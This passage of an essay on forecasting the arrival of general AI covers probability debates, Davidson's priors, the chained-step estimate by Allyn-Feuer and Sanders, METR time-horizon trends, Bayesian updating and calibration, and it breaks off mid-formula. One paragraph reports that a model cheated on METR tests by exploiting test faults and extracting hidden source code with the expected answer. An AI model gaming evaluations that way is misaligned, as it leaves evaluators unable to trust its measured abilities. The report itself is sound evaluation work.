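The boundaries between these states are not sharp. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, describe a spectrum that starts with coin tosses. Car accidents come next, where an insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on the data used. Political events are further along. A country leaving the eurozone, for example, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency, and each description suggests a different set of past cases. They put human extinction from AI further out still. The arrival of general AI probably falls between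 political events and human extinction from AI, since it at least resembles earlier technical advances.

### The case against a number

The simplest objection to giving a probability that general AI will arrive by a given date is that the number isn't based on a frequency. If an urn holds 400 white balls and 600 black ones, the chance of drawing a white ball is 40%, and repeated draws will confirm it. But nobody can rerun the 2020s to see how often general AI arrives.

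Narayanan and Kapoor accept three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: similar past cases, a theory that both sides trust, or the forecaster's own judgement. Scientists can use the first two for asteroids. They estimate how often large impacts occur from thousands of observed small ones, and they use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. For AI, some researchers have tried to deduce how much computation general AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain and estimating how much the brain uses. Both the assumption and the estimate are much less well established than the physics of asteroids.

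That leaves judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to a 2022 tournament on existential risks whose participants spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterwards, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent forecasting record, gave 0.38%.

Only some of this applies to a date for general AI. Much of the essay concerns probabilities so small that nobody can tell from a track record whether a forecaster exaggerates, and few people on either side of the RL debate put the chance of general AI by 2030 at one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept forecasts of AI milestones if the outcome is clear. They agreed with a 96% forecast on Metaculus of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but only because the question defined parity by exam results,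 and they thought this definition made the question nearly useless for policy. A better test would fix that problem. Their point about the brain estimates is harder to answer, because those estimates are about general AI itself.

Numbers can also suggest more precision than anyone has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates this with the credence a person should have that the world will warm by more than four degrees by 2080. If the answer is 0.75, why not 0.75001? Rounding removes the extra decimals, but people may still not understand the figure. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI catastrophe at only 15%. They would have reserved the label for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

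Another objection is that forecasters need a good explanation before they give a probability. In the online discussion of Ord's essay on RL, a critic of short timelines cited the physicist David Deutsch's view that science progresses by finding explanations that are hard to vary. A trend line without an account of its causes fails that standard. The critic accepted Ord's reasons for thinking that the easy gains from RL would run out. But people who accept those reasons and still expect the trend to continue, because some company will surely find a better method, no longer have an explanation for it, the critic argued. Money and researchers help, but nobody knows how much of either it takes to produce a new idea, so the wait could be 2 years, 20 or 200. The critic saw little value in asking people to guess probabilities at that point.

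In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani describes a way to make decisions without probabilities. People propose several courses of action, criticise each one and choose whichever best survives the criticism, putting in more effort when the decision matters more. This is good advice, but many criticisms depend on probabilities. For example, "This plan is useless unless general AI arrives by 2030" is a damaging criticism only if general AI probably won't arrive by then.

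The critic is right that a trend may end when its causes do. But the critic also called the chance of language models scaling up to general AI remote, and gave this as a reason to see little value in safety research that assumes they will. "Remote" is a judgement of probability, so if we know too little to say 2%, we also know too little to say "remote".

### What a number adds

Scott Alexander argues for using numerical probabilities in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He imagines a team of experts who conclude that people are "very unlikely" to reach Mars by 2050. The same words would describe a trip to Pluto by then, or to another galaxy, although the last would require new physics. "Unlikely" covers both 5% and 25%, but a space agency might plan differently for each. Similarly, two researchers could each call general AI through RL by 2030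 a real possibility, one meaning 3% and the other 40%, without noticing that they disagree.

Alexander answers the charge of false precision by arguing that a probability does not measure how much someone knows. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and a person who suspects that a coin is biased but has no idea which way should also say 50%. The number describes the balance between the outcomes, and a listener can ask how much evidence is behind it. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) likewise treats such a number as a statement about a person's beliefs, and suggests comparing it with a familiar game of chance. On that reading, 20% for the RL claim means the forecaster finds it as believable as drawing the one red ball from a bag of five.

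He also points to Samotsvety, a team of forecasters whose 17% predictions come true about 17% of the time. This shows that numbers for one-off events can be useful, but the team's record covers only questions whose answers are now known. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this skill may not carry over to other kinds of question. They would not believe a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announced that aliens would land within a year. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to them by a product manager at Metaculus, argues that stated probabilities make forecasters accountable, although no one can hold forecasters to account on the 2030 claim for several more years.

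A further argument is that people's actions imply rough odds even if they never state any. Suppose a company will lose $5 million if general AI arrives by 2030 and the company is unprepared, but it can avoid the loss by spending $1 million now. If *p* is the probability of arrival by 2030, doing nothing has an expected loss of 5*p* million dollars, so preparing is cheaper on average when *p* is above 20%. If the company prepares, it is acting as if *p* is at least 20%, and otherwise as if *p* is at most 20%.

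The choice shows only whether the company puts the probability above or below 20%, and even that assumes nothing else influenced it, such as a wish to impress investors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that being undecided differs from thinking two options equally good. If the company thought them exactly equal, a $1,000 discount on one would be enough to decide between them. A truly undecided company might remain undecided even with the discount, and no single value of *p* describes its state of mind.

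Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander that unique events can have probabilities, so the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. They object to governments restricting what people may do based on numbers that nobody can justify to those affected. Someone could therefore use a 20% estimate in their own planning and still doubt that a law should be based on it.

### Why "nobody knows" does not mean 50%

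Alexander says that a person who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should put the probability at 50%, though the rest of his argument does not need this claim. Many people reason the same way about dates. They think that because general AI will either arrive by 2030 or not, and nobody knows which, the chance is 50%.

The trouble is that the answer depends on how someone divides up the future. With two options, "by the end of 2030" and "later or never", each gets 50%. But the same person could use five:

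- by the end of 2030
- 2031 to 2040
- 2041 to 2060
- 2061 to 2100
- after 2100 or never

Each now gets 20%, so the chance of arrival by 2030 has fallen from 50% to 20% although nobody has learned anything.

Always using two options does not help. Someone who gives 50% to arrival by 2030 and, by the same reasoning, 50% to arrival by 2060 assigns no probability to the 30 years in between. This strangely implies that if general AI doesn't arrive by 2030, it certainly won't arrive by 2060.

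The problem remains even if everyone agrees on how to divide the calendar. Suppose that general AI requires 20 units of further progress and that the field completes between 1 and 10 units a year, so it will arrive in 2 to 20 years. A forecaster who treats every arrival time in that range as equally likely gives an 11% chance of arrival within four years. Another, who treats every speed as equally likely, gives a 56% chance, because arrival within four years requires at least 5 units a year. Their answers differ even though they have the same information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a real example from climate science, where ice can be described by how long it stays in a cloud or how fast it falls out.

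The coin of unknown bias avoids this problem because swapping the labels "heads" and "tails" would leave a person in the same position as before. "By 2030" and "not by 2030" lack that symmetry, since the first covers only a few years and the second covers all later years as well as the possibility that general AI never comes. Alexander adds that people know relevant things about AI that should move them away from 50%, but it is better to start with that knowledge than with 50%.

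### A range instead of a number

A person can also give a range instead of a single number. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, the economist John Maynard Keynes argued as early as 1921 that nobody can put a number on the probability of every argument.

In the modern version, a person's beliefs are like a committee whose members each have a complete set of exact probabilities. For a coin known to be fair, every member says 50%. For a coin of unknown bias, members may say anything from 0 to 100%. On the RL claim, one member might accept Ord's slope, another might double it, and a third might think that current methods can never produce general AI. If their probabilities for 2030 run from 5% to 40%, that range represents the person's belief.

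Exact probabilities for two events may still give only a range for the probability of both. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that RL becomes much cheaper and a 70% chance that pretraining keeps improving quickly, but has no idea how the two are related. The chance of both is at least 30%, because the two figures add up to 130% and so must overlap by at least 30 percentage points. It is at most 60%, because both together cannot be more likely than either one alone. A single figure such as 42%, which assumes the two are independent, goes beyond what the person knows.

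A common rule for choosing with a range of probabilities is maximality. As *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* explains it, a person prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in the range. They may choose any option if no other is preferred to it.

For the company with a $5 million risk, the rule allows either choice. At 5%, doing nothing has an expected loss of $250,000, which is less than the $1 million cost of preparing, but at 40% the expected loss rises to $2 million. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares this rule with several others, including two that would break the tie. Judging each option by its worst expected result favors preparing, while judging by the best favors doing nothing. The range of probabilities gives no reason to prefer either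 rule, so the decision depends on the company's attitude to uncertainty.

A very wide range can also stop a person from learning. Suppose a new result is ten times as likely if the RL claim is true as if it is false. Each committee member should then multiply their odds by ten. A member at 50% moves to 91%, one at 1% moves to 9%, and one at 0.01% reaches only about 0.1%. If the committee has members arbitrarily close to 0% and 100%, it will still have them after the result, so the range stays the same. More evidence of the same kind would not help. Lyon (2017) discusses this as the inductive learning problem.

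A narrower range avoids the worst of this problem. After the same result, a range of 5% to 40% becomes roughly 34% to 87%, which is wider but lies entirely above 20%, so the company should prepare. But someone had to choose the original limits, and choosing 5% over 4% is as hard to justify as choosing 0.75 over 0.75001.

The width of a range does not show how much evidence there is. A range can be wide because two equally reliable witnesses contradict each other or because there is no witness at all. The RL debate has plenty of evidence, much of it conflicting.

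Defenders of single numbers can also show how firmly they hold one by saying how far new evidence would move it. If someone starts by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, their probability of heads on the first toss is 50%, and seeing one head raises it to 67% for the next. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, their probability is also 50%, but another head barely changes it. A forecaster who says "20%, but one good result would take me to 50%" tells the listener much more than one who just says 20%, and still gives the company a figure it can use. For most purposes this seems better than a range, though a range is a more honest report from someone who cannot choose between two models of the process.

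### Ord's broad timeline

Ord argued in 2025 that cheap RL scaling would soon end, and in *Broad timelines* (Ord, 2026) he gives probabilities for when "transformative AI" will arrive. He defines this loosely as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away, so he gives a 10% chance to arrival before about 2029 and another 10% to arrival after about 2126.

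Ord's view differs from a range of probabilities because he spreads a single set of probabilities over many dates, which still implies a definite figure for any particular year. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. That figure doesn't transfer directly to the RL claim, because it covers every route to AI and because transformative AI requires more than matching people at most cognitive work.

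Ord's main reason for such a wide spread is that informed people continue to disagree. A confident forecaster has to assume that equally informed opponents are very unlikely to see the matter more clearly, although in disagreements between equals the opponent does so about half the time. Ord adds that many supposedly confident forecasters have wide spreads themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is famous for short timelines. His most likely single year for AI that equals top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will arrive by then. His median is 2030, and he gives at least a 10% chance that it won't arrive until after 2050.

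A broad range of possible dates does not determine how likely arrival by 2030 is. One reply to Ord's essay accepts his apparent thesis and still gives a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years. Ord suggests that mixing the forecasts of three experts who disagree is a reasonable approach. If they gave 50%, 20% and 5% for 2030, an equal mixture would give 25%, and the company with the $5 million risk would prepare. If the company kept the range of 5% to 50% instead, it would have no answer about whether to prepare. But the 25% depends on weighting the experts equally, and nobody has a good way to check whether they deserve equal weight.

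Ord also warns against using uncertainty as permission to choose a convenient date. He compares a minister who does this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as if it won't because the experts also consider that credible. The philosopher William James took a more permissive view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises as a freedom to believe anything consistent with the evidence. That may be harmless when little depends on the belief, but the mayor is risking the town by treating an 80% chance of safety as certainty.

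The same mistake is possible in the other direction. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), recorded in July, Ord said he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months, but he doesn't plan as if it were certain. He once thought he had no time left to write another book, because a book takes about five years to have much effect. But he estimates a one in five chance that a book would come too late, so it would still have about 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

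## Building a probability for a date and revising it

People who estimate the probability of general AI by a given date usually start with a rough figure and revise it as evidence comes in. To get that figure, they can count the years in which researchers have tried and failed to build general AI, multiply the probabilities of the steps it would take, or extend a trend in what models can do. These methods give widely different answers, mostly because each leaves out evidence that another relies on.

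### Counting past failures

In 2021, Tom Davidson wrote a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy that deliberately ignored almost everything about AI except how long and how hard people had worked on it. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field began, and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had yet succeeded. He asked what probability this person should give to general AI by the end of 2036, defining it strictly as a system that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

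Davidson adapted a rule that the mathematician Laplace devised for predicting sunrises. Someone who has seen the sun rise on each of *N* days, and knows nothing else, should give a probability of (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2) that it will rise tomorrow. This is the fraction of days with a sunrise if they add two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without. Applied unchanged to AI, the rule implies a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

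Davidson's version keeps one imaginary success, which he calls a virtual success, but adds many more imaginary failures. With 299 of them, the chance of success in the first year is 1/300. Each real year without general AI adds another failure, so after *n* failed years the chance for the next year is 1/(300 + *n*). To find the chance over several years, one multiplies the chances of failing in each year and subtracts the result from 1. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves a simple formula for the next *m* years:

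P(arrival) = *m* / (299 + *n* + *m*)

At the end of 2020 there had been 64 failed years, and 16 remained until the end of 2036. The formula gives 16/379, or about 4%, which matches Davidson's figure. At the end of 2026 there will have been 70 failed years, with ten remaining, so the chance falls to 10/379, or about 2.6%. Almost all of the fall comes from having fewer years left, since the chance for a single year hardly changes, from 1/364 to 1/370. Also counting from the end of 2026, the formula gives a 1.1% chance by the end of 2030.

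The arithmetic is sound, but the 1/300 is largely a matter of judgement. Davidson looked for reference classes, sets of past cases that resemble the development of general AI. One was ambitious technology that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He listed 11 examples, which took a median of 75 years, but the list was biased because all of them had succeeded. He took 1/50 as the optimistic reading, which implies a 50% chance within 50 years, and 1/300 as the conservative one, which implies 25% within a century. Another class, notable mathematical conjectures, had better data but resembled AI less. Mathematicians have about a 1/170 chance of settling one in any given year.

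The count of failed years could also start later. Neural networks became the main method in much of AI after 2012, and decades of failure with other methods may be poor evidence about them. Counting from 2012 gives 14 failed years by the end of 2026. With a first-year chance of 1/50, the probability of general AI by the end of 2036 is 10/(49 + 14 + 10), or about 14%.

| First-year chance | Clock starts in 1956 | Clock starts in 2012 |
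|---|---|---|
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1/50 | 7.8% | 13.7% |

The later start makes little difference by itself, because 56 extra failures add little to 299 imaginary ones, but it matters much more when there are only 49. Davidson found the same pattern. He thought a first-year chance above 1/50 would be hard to justify, so the bottom right corner is close to the highest probability his method allows when it counts calendar years.

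His estimates were higher when he defined trials by effort instead. If each trial is a fixed percentage increase in the computation developers use, his central estimate for 2036 rises from 4% to 15%, because he expected computation to grow quickly enough to fit many trials into the years ahead. After weighing several such versions, he settled on about 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

This formula treats all programs short of general AI alike, whether they prove new theorems or cannot finish a sentence. Davidson lists this among the weaknesses of his method. In 2021 he thought it made his near-term figures too high, because the systems of the time were so far from general AI. By 2026 this weakness may well make them too low. His figure is therefore best used as a starting point by someone who has not yet looked at recent progress.

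It also supports confident sceptics less than it seems to. With a first-year chance of 1/300, 64 years of failure reduced the annual chance by less than a fifth. Anyone who used this method in 2021 and gave much less than 5% for 2036 must have believed, before research began, that general AI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

### Multiplying a chain of conditions

A forecaster can instead list every step that must succeed for general AI to arrive by a given date. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written for an Open Philanthropy contest. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI, so neither was hostile to the technology. They estimated the probability of each step, assuming the earlier steps had succeeded.

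| Step needed by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for general AI | 60% |
| A way for it to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
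| No derailment by economic depression | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The step on fast learning mostly concerns RL. People learn many skills by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting before they try again, and some skills take decades. If an AI had to go through the same sequence, it might run out of time even with good algorithms. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders therefore thought developers would need either good simulations or a way for many copies to learn in parallel, and they gave this a 40% chance.

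Allyn-Feuer and Sanders adjusted many of their figures for the success of earlier steps, so some critics were not quite right to object that the estimate treats the steps as independent. They assumed, for example, that a world close to general AI would build chip factories much faster than today's world and face a greater risk of war. Their adjustments may still be too small. If the first systems are good at AI research, the chances of cheap computing and good robots might rise far more than they allowed.

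The more serious problem is that several steps are not strictly necessary. A war over Taiwan would make general AI harder to build by 2043, but a sufficiently good algorithm might still get there with fewer chips. Suppose a journey has five stages, each equally likely to take a little more or a little less than an hour. The chance of finishing within five hours is about 50%, since a fast stage can make up for a slow one. But the chance that all five stages take less than an hour is 1/32, or about 3%. Multiplying the five chances gives this lower figure, even though the journey can finish on time without every stage being fast. Making each chance conditional on the previous stages does not fix this.

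A chain of probabilities can also leave out routes to general AI. In an online discussion of the estimate, a critic noted that developers already run many copies of an RL system in parallel. One of the two forecasters replied that this works for AlphaZero because a computer can easily simulate the board and score the game, whereas makers of self-driving cars have had to collect expensive experience on real roads. He also mentioned a way around this problem: AI could first become excellent at AI research through parallel RL, then work out how to learn everything else. If that route alone has a 5% chance of succeeding by the date, the total probability must be at least 5%, however small the product of the chain.

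Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated some of these objections. They argued that their steps were generic and so did not leave out parallel routes, but admitted that a framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They invited readers to substitute their own figures and predicted that few would get above 10%. To reach 10%, the ten figures would have to average about 79%. Many people would hesitate to give an uncertain step a figure that high, and repeating that caution ten times greatly lowers the result.

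Their definition also lowers the probability, since it requires AI to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at scale. A claim about work done at a computer doesn't require robots, and a claim about a single working system doesn't require mass production of chips. Removing those two steps raises the result from 0.4% to 1.4%. The lowest figure in the chain, 16% for running costs, depends heavily on an estimate of how much computation the brain does. Raising that figure to 60% as well brings the result to about 5%. The list of steps is still useful because it shows which figures someone would have to dispute to reach a different answer.

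### Extending a trend

Neither method makes much use of the speed of recent progress. The most popular trend for measuring that speed is growth in the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. To measure the horizon, METR pays experts to do a set of tasks, fits a curve relating a model's success to the experts' times, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

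Suppose the longest horizon is 16 hours and a forecaster wants to know when it will reach 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. That would take log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, doublings. The wait depends on the doubling time used, and METR (2026) published three in January, for models released over different periods.

| Models included | Doubling time | Wait for 3.4 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 665 days |
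| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 443 days |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 300 days |

If the horizon was 16 hours in early May 2026, it would reach a working month in March 2027 at the fastest rate and in March 2028 at the slowest, a fairly small gap. By the end of 2030, however, the slowest rate gives a horizon of about three working years and the fastest more than 4,000. Long extrapolations therefore depend almost entirely on the choice of rate. The fastest rate covers a period in which companies greatly expanded RL from a small base. If Ord is right that this cannot continue cheaply, that rate is a poor guide to 2030.

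The figure of 16 hours is also about the longest that METR's older tests could measure. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, evaluators need plenty of tasks that the model fails, and few of these remained for the best models. The tests included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

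The choice of tasks also affects the rate. When METR revised its tests in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although most of the models were the same. Errors in the level of the horizon matter less. METR (2026) suggested in March that uncertainty about task lengths might make the horizons of leading models about 30% too high, though it could not rule out anything from 0 to 60%. A 30% reduction is equivalent to losing about half a doubling, so it delays each date by 46 to 101 days.

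Some models also cheat on tests. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited faults in the test, and in one task it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR found that the model's horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts.

METR has since added longer tasks. The new results came out on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a news report that relies partly on The Information, Faisal (2026) writes that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, going from 40 hours to 167 would take seven to eight months. The trend has apparently slowed little, if at all, since January.

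### From a time horizon to general AI

Even a reliable date for a month-long horizon would not tell us when general AI will arrive. METR gives several reasons why a model with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do every job. The tasks are self-contained and mostly involve software, and a program can usually score them. The people timed on the tasks also knew little about each project beforehand, so a task that took them eight hours might take an experienced employee much less.

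Horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) reported that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. If both double at the same speed, visual computer use is five to seven doublings behind, or about 15 months to three and a half years, depending on the doubling time.

Results from work inside AI companies are also lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam finds that the length of task models complete 80% of the time is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the company's favour, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's tests are 33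 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google one.

Naam thinks this gap is growing, so extending METR's trend will be increasingly misleading. OpenAI's data give some support to a less pessimistic reading. In March its agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they did better than that on tasks twice as long. So the length of task they could complete 23% of the time at least doubled in about seven months. That is consistent with METR's slowest rate, though the growth could have been faster. Naam uses a stricter success rate and looks mainly at June to October, so both findings can be true.

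To turn a trend into a probability, a forecaster needs to judge separately what would follow from it. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that the horizon will reach a working month by the end of 2028 and, if it does, a 25% chance that a system will meet the whole RL claim by the end of 2030, including the condition that RL was essential. If we ignore the chance of success without such a horizon, the probability of the claim being met by then is 0.80 × 0.25, or 20%. The trend data mostly help to estimate the 80%. The 25% is much harder to justify, and differences over it account for most of the disagreement about general AI among people who agree about the trend.

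### Revising the figure

New evidence should change this 20% by an amount that depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

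One of the tasks requiring judgement in METR's November tests was to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Suppose, for illustration, that the forecaster starts with a 20% credence that RL will reach general AI by 2030, and thinks such a poor result had a 40% chance if it will and an 80% chance if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 0.5, so the odds fall from 0.25 to 0.125 and the credence falls to about 11%.

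The forecaster then reads that OpenAI's agents raised their success rate on research tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35% in seven months. If this result had a 60% chance of occurring if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false, the ratio is 3. The odds rise from 0.125 to 0.375, and the credence rises from 11% to about 27%. The order of the two findings doesn't change the answer, as long as the forecaster judges whichever comes second in light of the first.

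The forecaster has to estimate the 40%, 80%, 60% and 20%, but the formula ensures that they consider how likely the evidence would be both if the claim were true and if it were false. A forecaster can easily notice that fast progress on research tasks is what they would expect if general AI were coming, and forget to ask how often it would happen anyway. A second forecaster who gives that progress a 50% chance even if the claim is false would get a ratio of 1.2 and raise their probability from 11% to only 13%. The two can then argue about whether 20% or 50% is the better estimate, which is easier than arguing about the whole claim for 2030.

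Forecasters who feel sure that next year's results will raise their estimate should raise it now, because under this method the current estimate should equal the average of the possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose, starting again from 20%, that a coming test has a 90% chance of a good result if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false. The overall chance of a good result is then 42%. A good result would raise the estimate to about 43%, and a bad one would lower it to about 3%. The weighted average of these two estimates, before rounding, is 20%.

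### Double counting

Multiplying likelihood ratios works only if each one measures what a piece of evidence adds to the evidence already counted. Different AI benchmarks often measure much the same progress. Naam describes a forecasters' rule of thumb that about five points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon at 80% success. Someone who has seen the index rise can therefore predict most of the rise in the horizon.

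Suppose a forecaster starts at 20% and thinks a rise in the index is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The rise takes their probability to 43%. If they treat a longer horizon as separate evidence with the same ratio, they reach 69%. But given that the index has risen, a longer horizon might have a 90% chance if the claim is true and a 75% chance if it is false. Its ratio is then only 1.2, which should raise the probability from 43% to 47%.

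The duplication is sometimes hard to see. Naam also reports an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd derived it from Anthropic's internal capability index by assuming a link between the index and task length, so it is not the fresh measurement of the horizon that it appears to be. Forecasts by prominent researchers raise the same problem. Many of these researchers have looked at the same few charts, so ten of their forecasts are weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

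A forecaster can also count evidence twice by using evidence that the starting figure already reflects. The 20% above came from METR's trend, so the speed of that trend is not a reason to raise it. Only a departure from the trend, or evidence of another kind, should change it. Davidson's formula uses no evidence about model abilities, so someone who starts from it can still count all of that evidence. But the formula already accounts for the absence of general AI so far, so they should not count that again.

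### Results that both sides expected

Many sceptics expect RL to keep improving models at mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, but doubt that the improvement will spread to work that is hard to check, such as choosing a research direction. Another record in a mathematics competition is therefore about as likely if they are right as if RL will soon reach general AI, so its ratio is close to 1, however impressive it is. The METR tests of judgement are more useful because the two sides expect different results from them. Newsroom America reports that in another of those tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

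A surprising event does not necessarily have a large likelihood ratio. An outage that delayed a model by a month would be surprising, but it would be about equally probable whether general AI was four years away or forty.

In early November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises the main finding as progress at roughly twice the earlier rate (with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times), probably mostly because of AI. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors.) Mowshowitz wrote that he had changed his view only slightly because he had already expected something like this. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

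A forecaster can make a large revision after this report without having made an earlier mistake. In the example above, a forecaster who gave a good result a probability of 42% would more than double their credence on seeing it. Mowshowitz says a large revision suggests an earlier mistake, but this criticism applies better to people who ignored evidence they already had, such as the companies' own statements that AI was speeding up their work.

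### What companies choose to publish

Much of the evidence about leading models comes from the companies that sell them, and they decide what to release. GPT-6 Astra's headline score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well a system learns unfamiliar puzzle environments, was 99.9%. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains that the model achieved this with specialised software around it. With the test's neutral software, it scored 62.7%. A reader who sees only the higher score will overestimate what the model can do without the specialised software.

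A forecaster can allow for this kind of selection by asking how likely the *published* result was. Suppose a company runs ten tests and announces only the best result. For simplicity, suppose also that the tests are independent and that each has a 40% chance of a spectacular score if the RL claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false. A spectacular score on a single test chosen in advance has a ratio of 4 and would raise a credence of 20% to 50%. But the chance of at least one spectacular score in ten is over 99% if the claim is true and 65% if it is false, so the ratio falls to about 1.5 and the credence should rise only to about 28%.

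The remedy is to give more weight to results that a company committed to publishing, or that it had little reason to show off. OpenAI's research figures deserve some of this extra weight. They include a 79% success rate on monitoring training runs but only 25% on writing code for the systems that run its models, and a company seeking only publicity would probably have left out the lower figure. However, OpenAI chose the categories and made the estimates itself.

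Outside evaluators reduce the problem but do not remove it. METR noted that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's June post on GPT-5.6 Sol. For the assessment of Anthropic, METR could share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that best informed them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible, but it does not show whether the redacted evidence would make an outsider more or less confident. METR found that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

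Outsiders can't read the redacted evidence, so they have to take METR's conclusion partly on trust. Suppose METR would report a large acceleration in Anthropic's research 90% of the time if there was one and 20% of the time if there was not. Its report would then have a likelihood ratio of 4.5 in favor of a large acceleration. Someone who could read the redacted evidence might be justified in using a ratio of 20, but everyone else has to use 4.5.

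## What calibration is and what it would require here

A forecaster can do this arithmetic correctly and still put poor numbers into it. The usual check is to compare many of their past probabilities with what happened. They are well calibrated if about 70% of the things they called 70% likely came true, about 20% of the things they called 20% likely, and so on. Nobody can make this comparison for the arrival of general AI, which will happen once at most. Forecasters can instead build a record on questions that resolve sooner, though it is unclear how much anyone can learn from that record about how accurate their forecasts for 2030 are.

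### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Two imaginary forecasters, Anna and Ben, give probabilities for the same ten events, and five of the events happen. Anna says 50% every time. She is perfectly calibrated, since half of the events happen, but her forecasts don't distinguish one event from another. Ben says 80% for five events, four of which happen, and 20% for the other five, one of which happens. He is also perfectly calibrated, and he shows discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities, on average, to events that happen than to events that don't.

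The Brier score reflects both qualities. For each event, it is the squared gap between the stated probability *f* and the outcome *x*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

score = (*f* − *x*)²

A forecaster's overall score is the average squared error, and lower is better. Anna is off by 0.5 every time, so she scores 0.25. Ben is off by 0.2 on eight events and by 0.8 on two, so he scores (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64)/10 = 0.16.

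Clara says 60% for every event that happens and 40% for every event that doesn't. Her discrimination is perfect, but her calibration is poor because the events she gives a 60% chance always happen. She also scores 0.16. A listener who knew her habit could read 60% as "yes" and 40% as "no" and never be wrong, but no such correction would improve Ben's forecasts.

A formula that A. H. Murphy published in 1973 separates the two qualities:

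Brier score = miscalibration + uncertainty − resolution

In symbols, suppose a forecaster answers *N* questions and gives the probability *f*ₖ to *n*ₖ of them, of which a share *o*ₖ come true. If *ō* is the share of all *N* that come true, then

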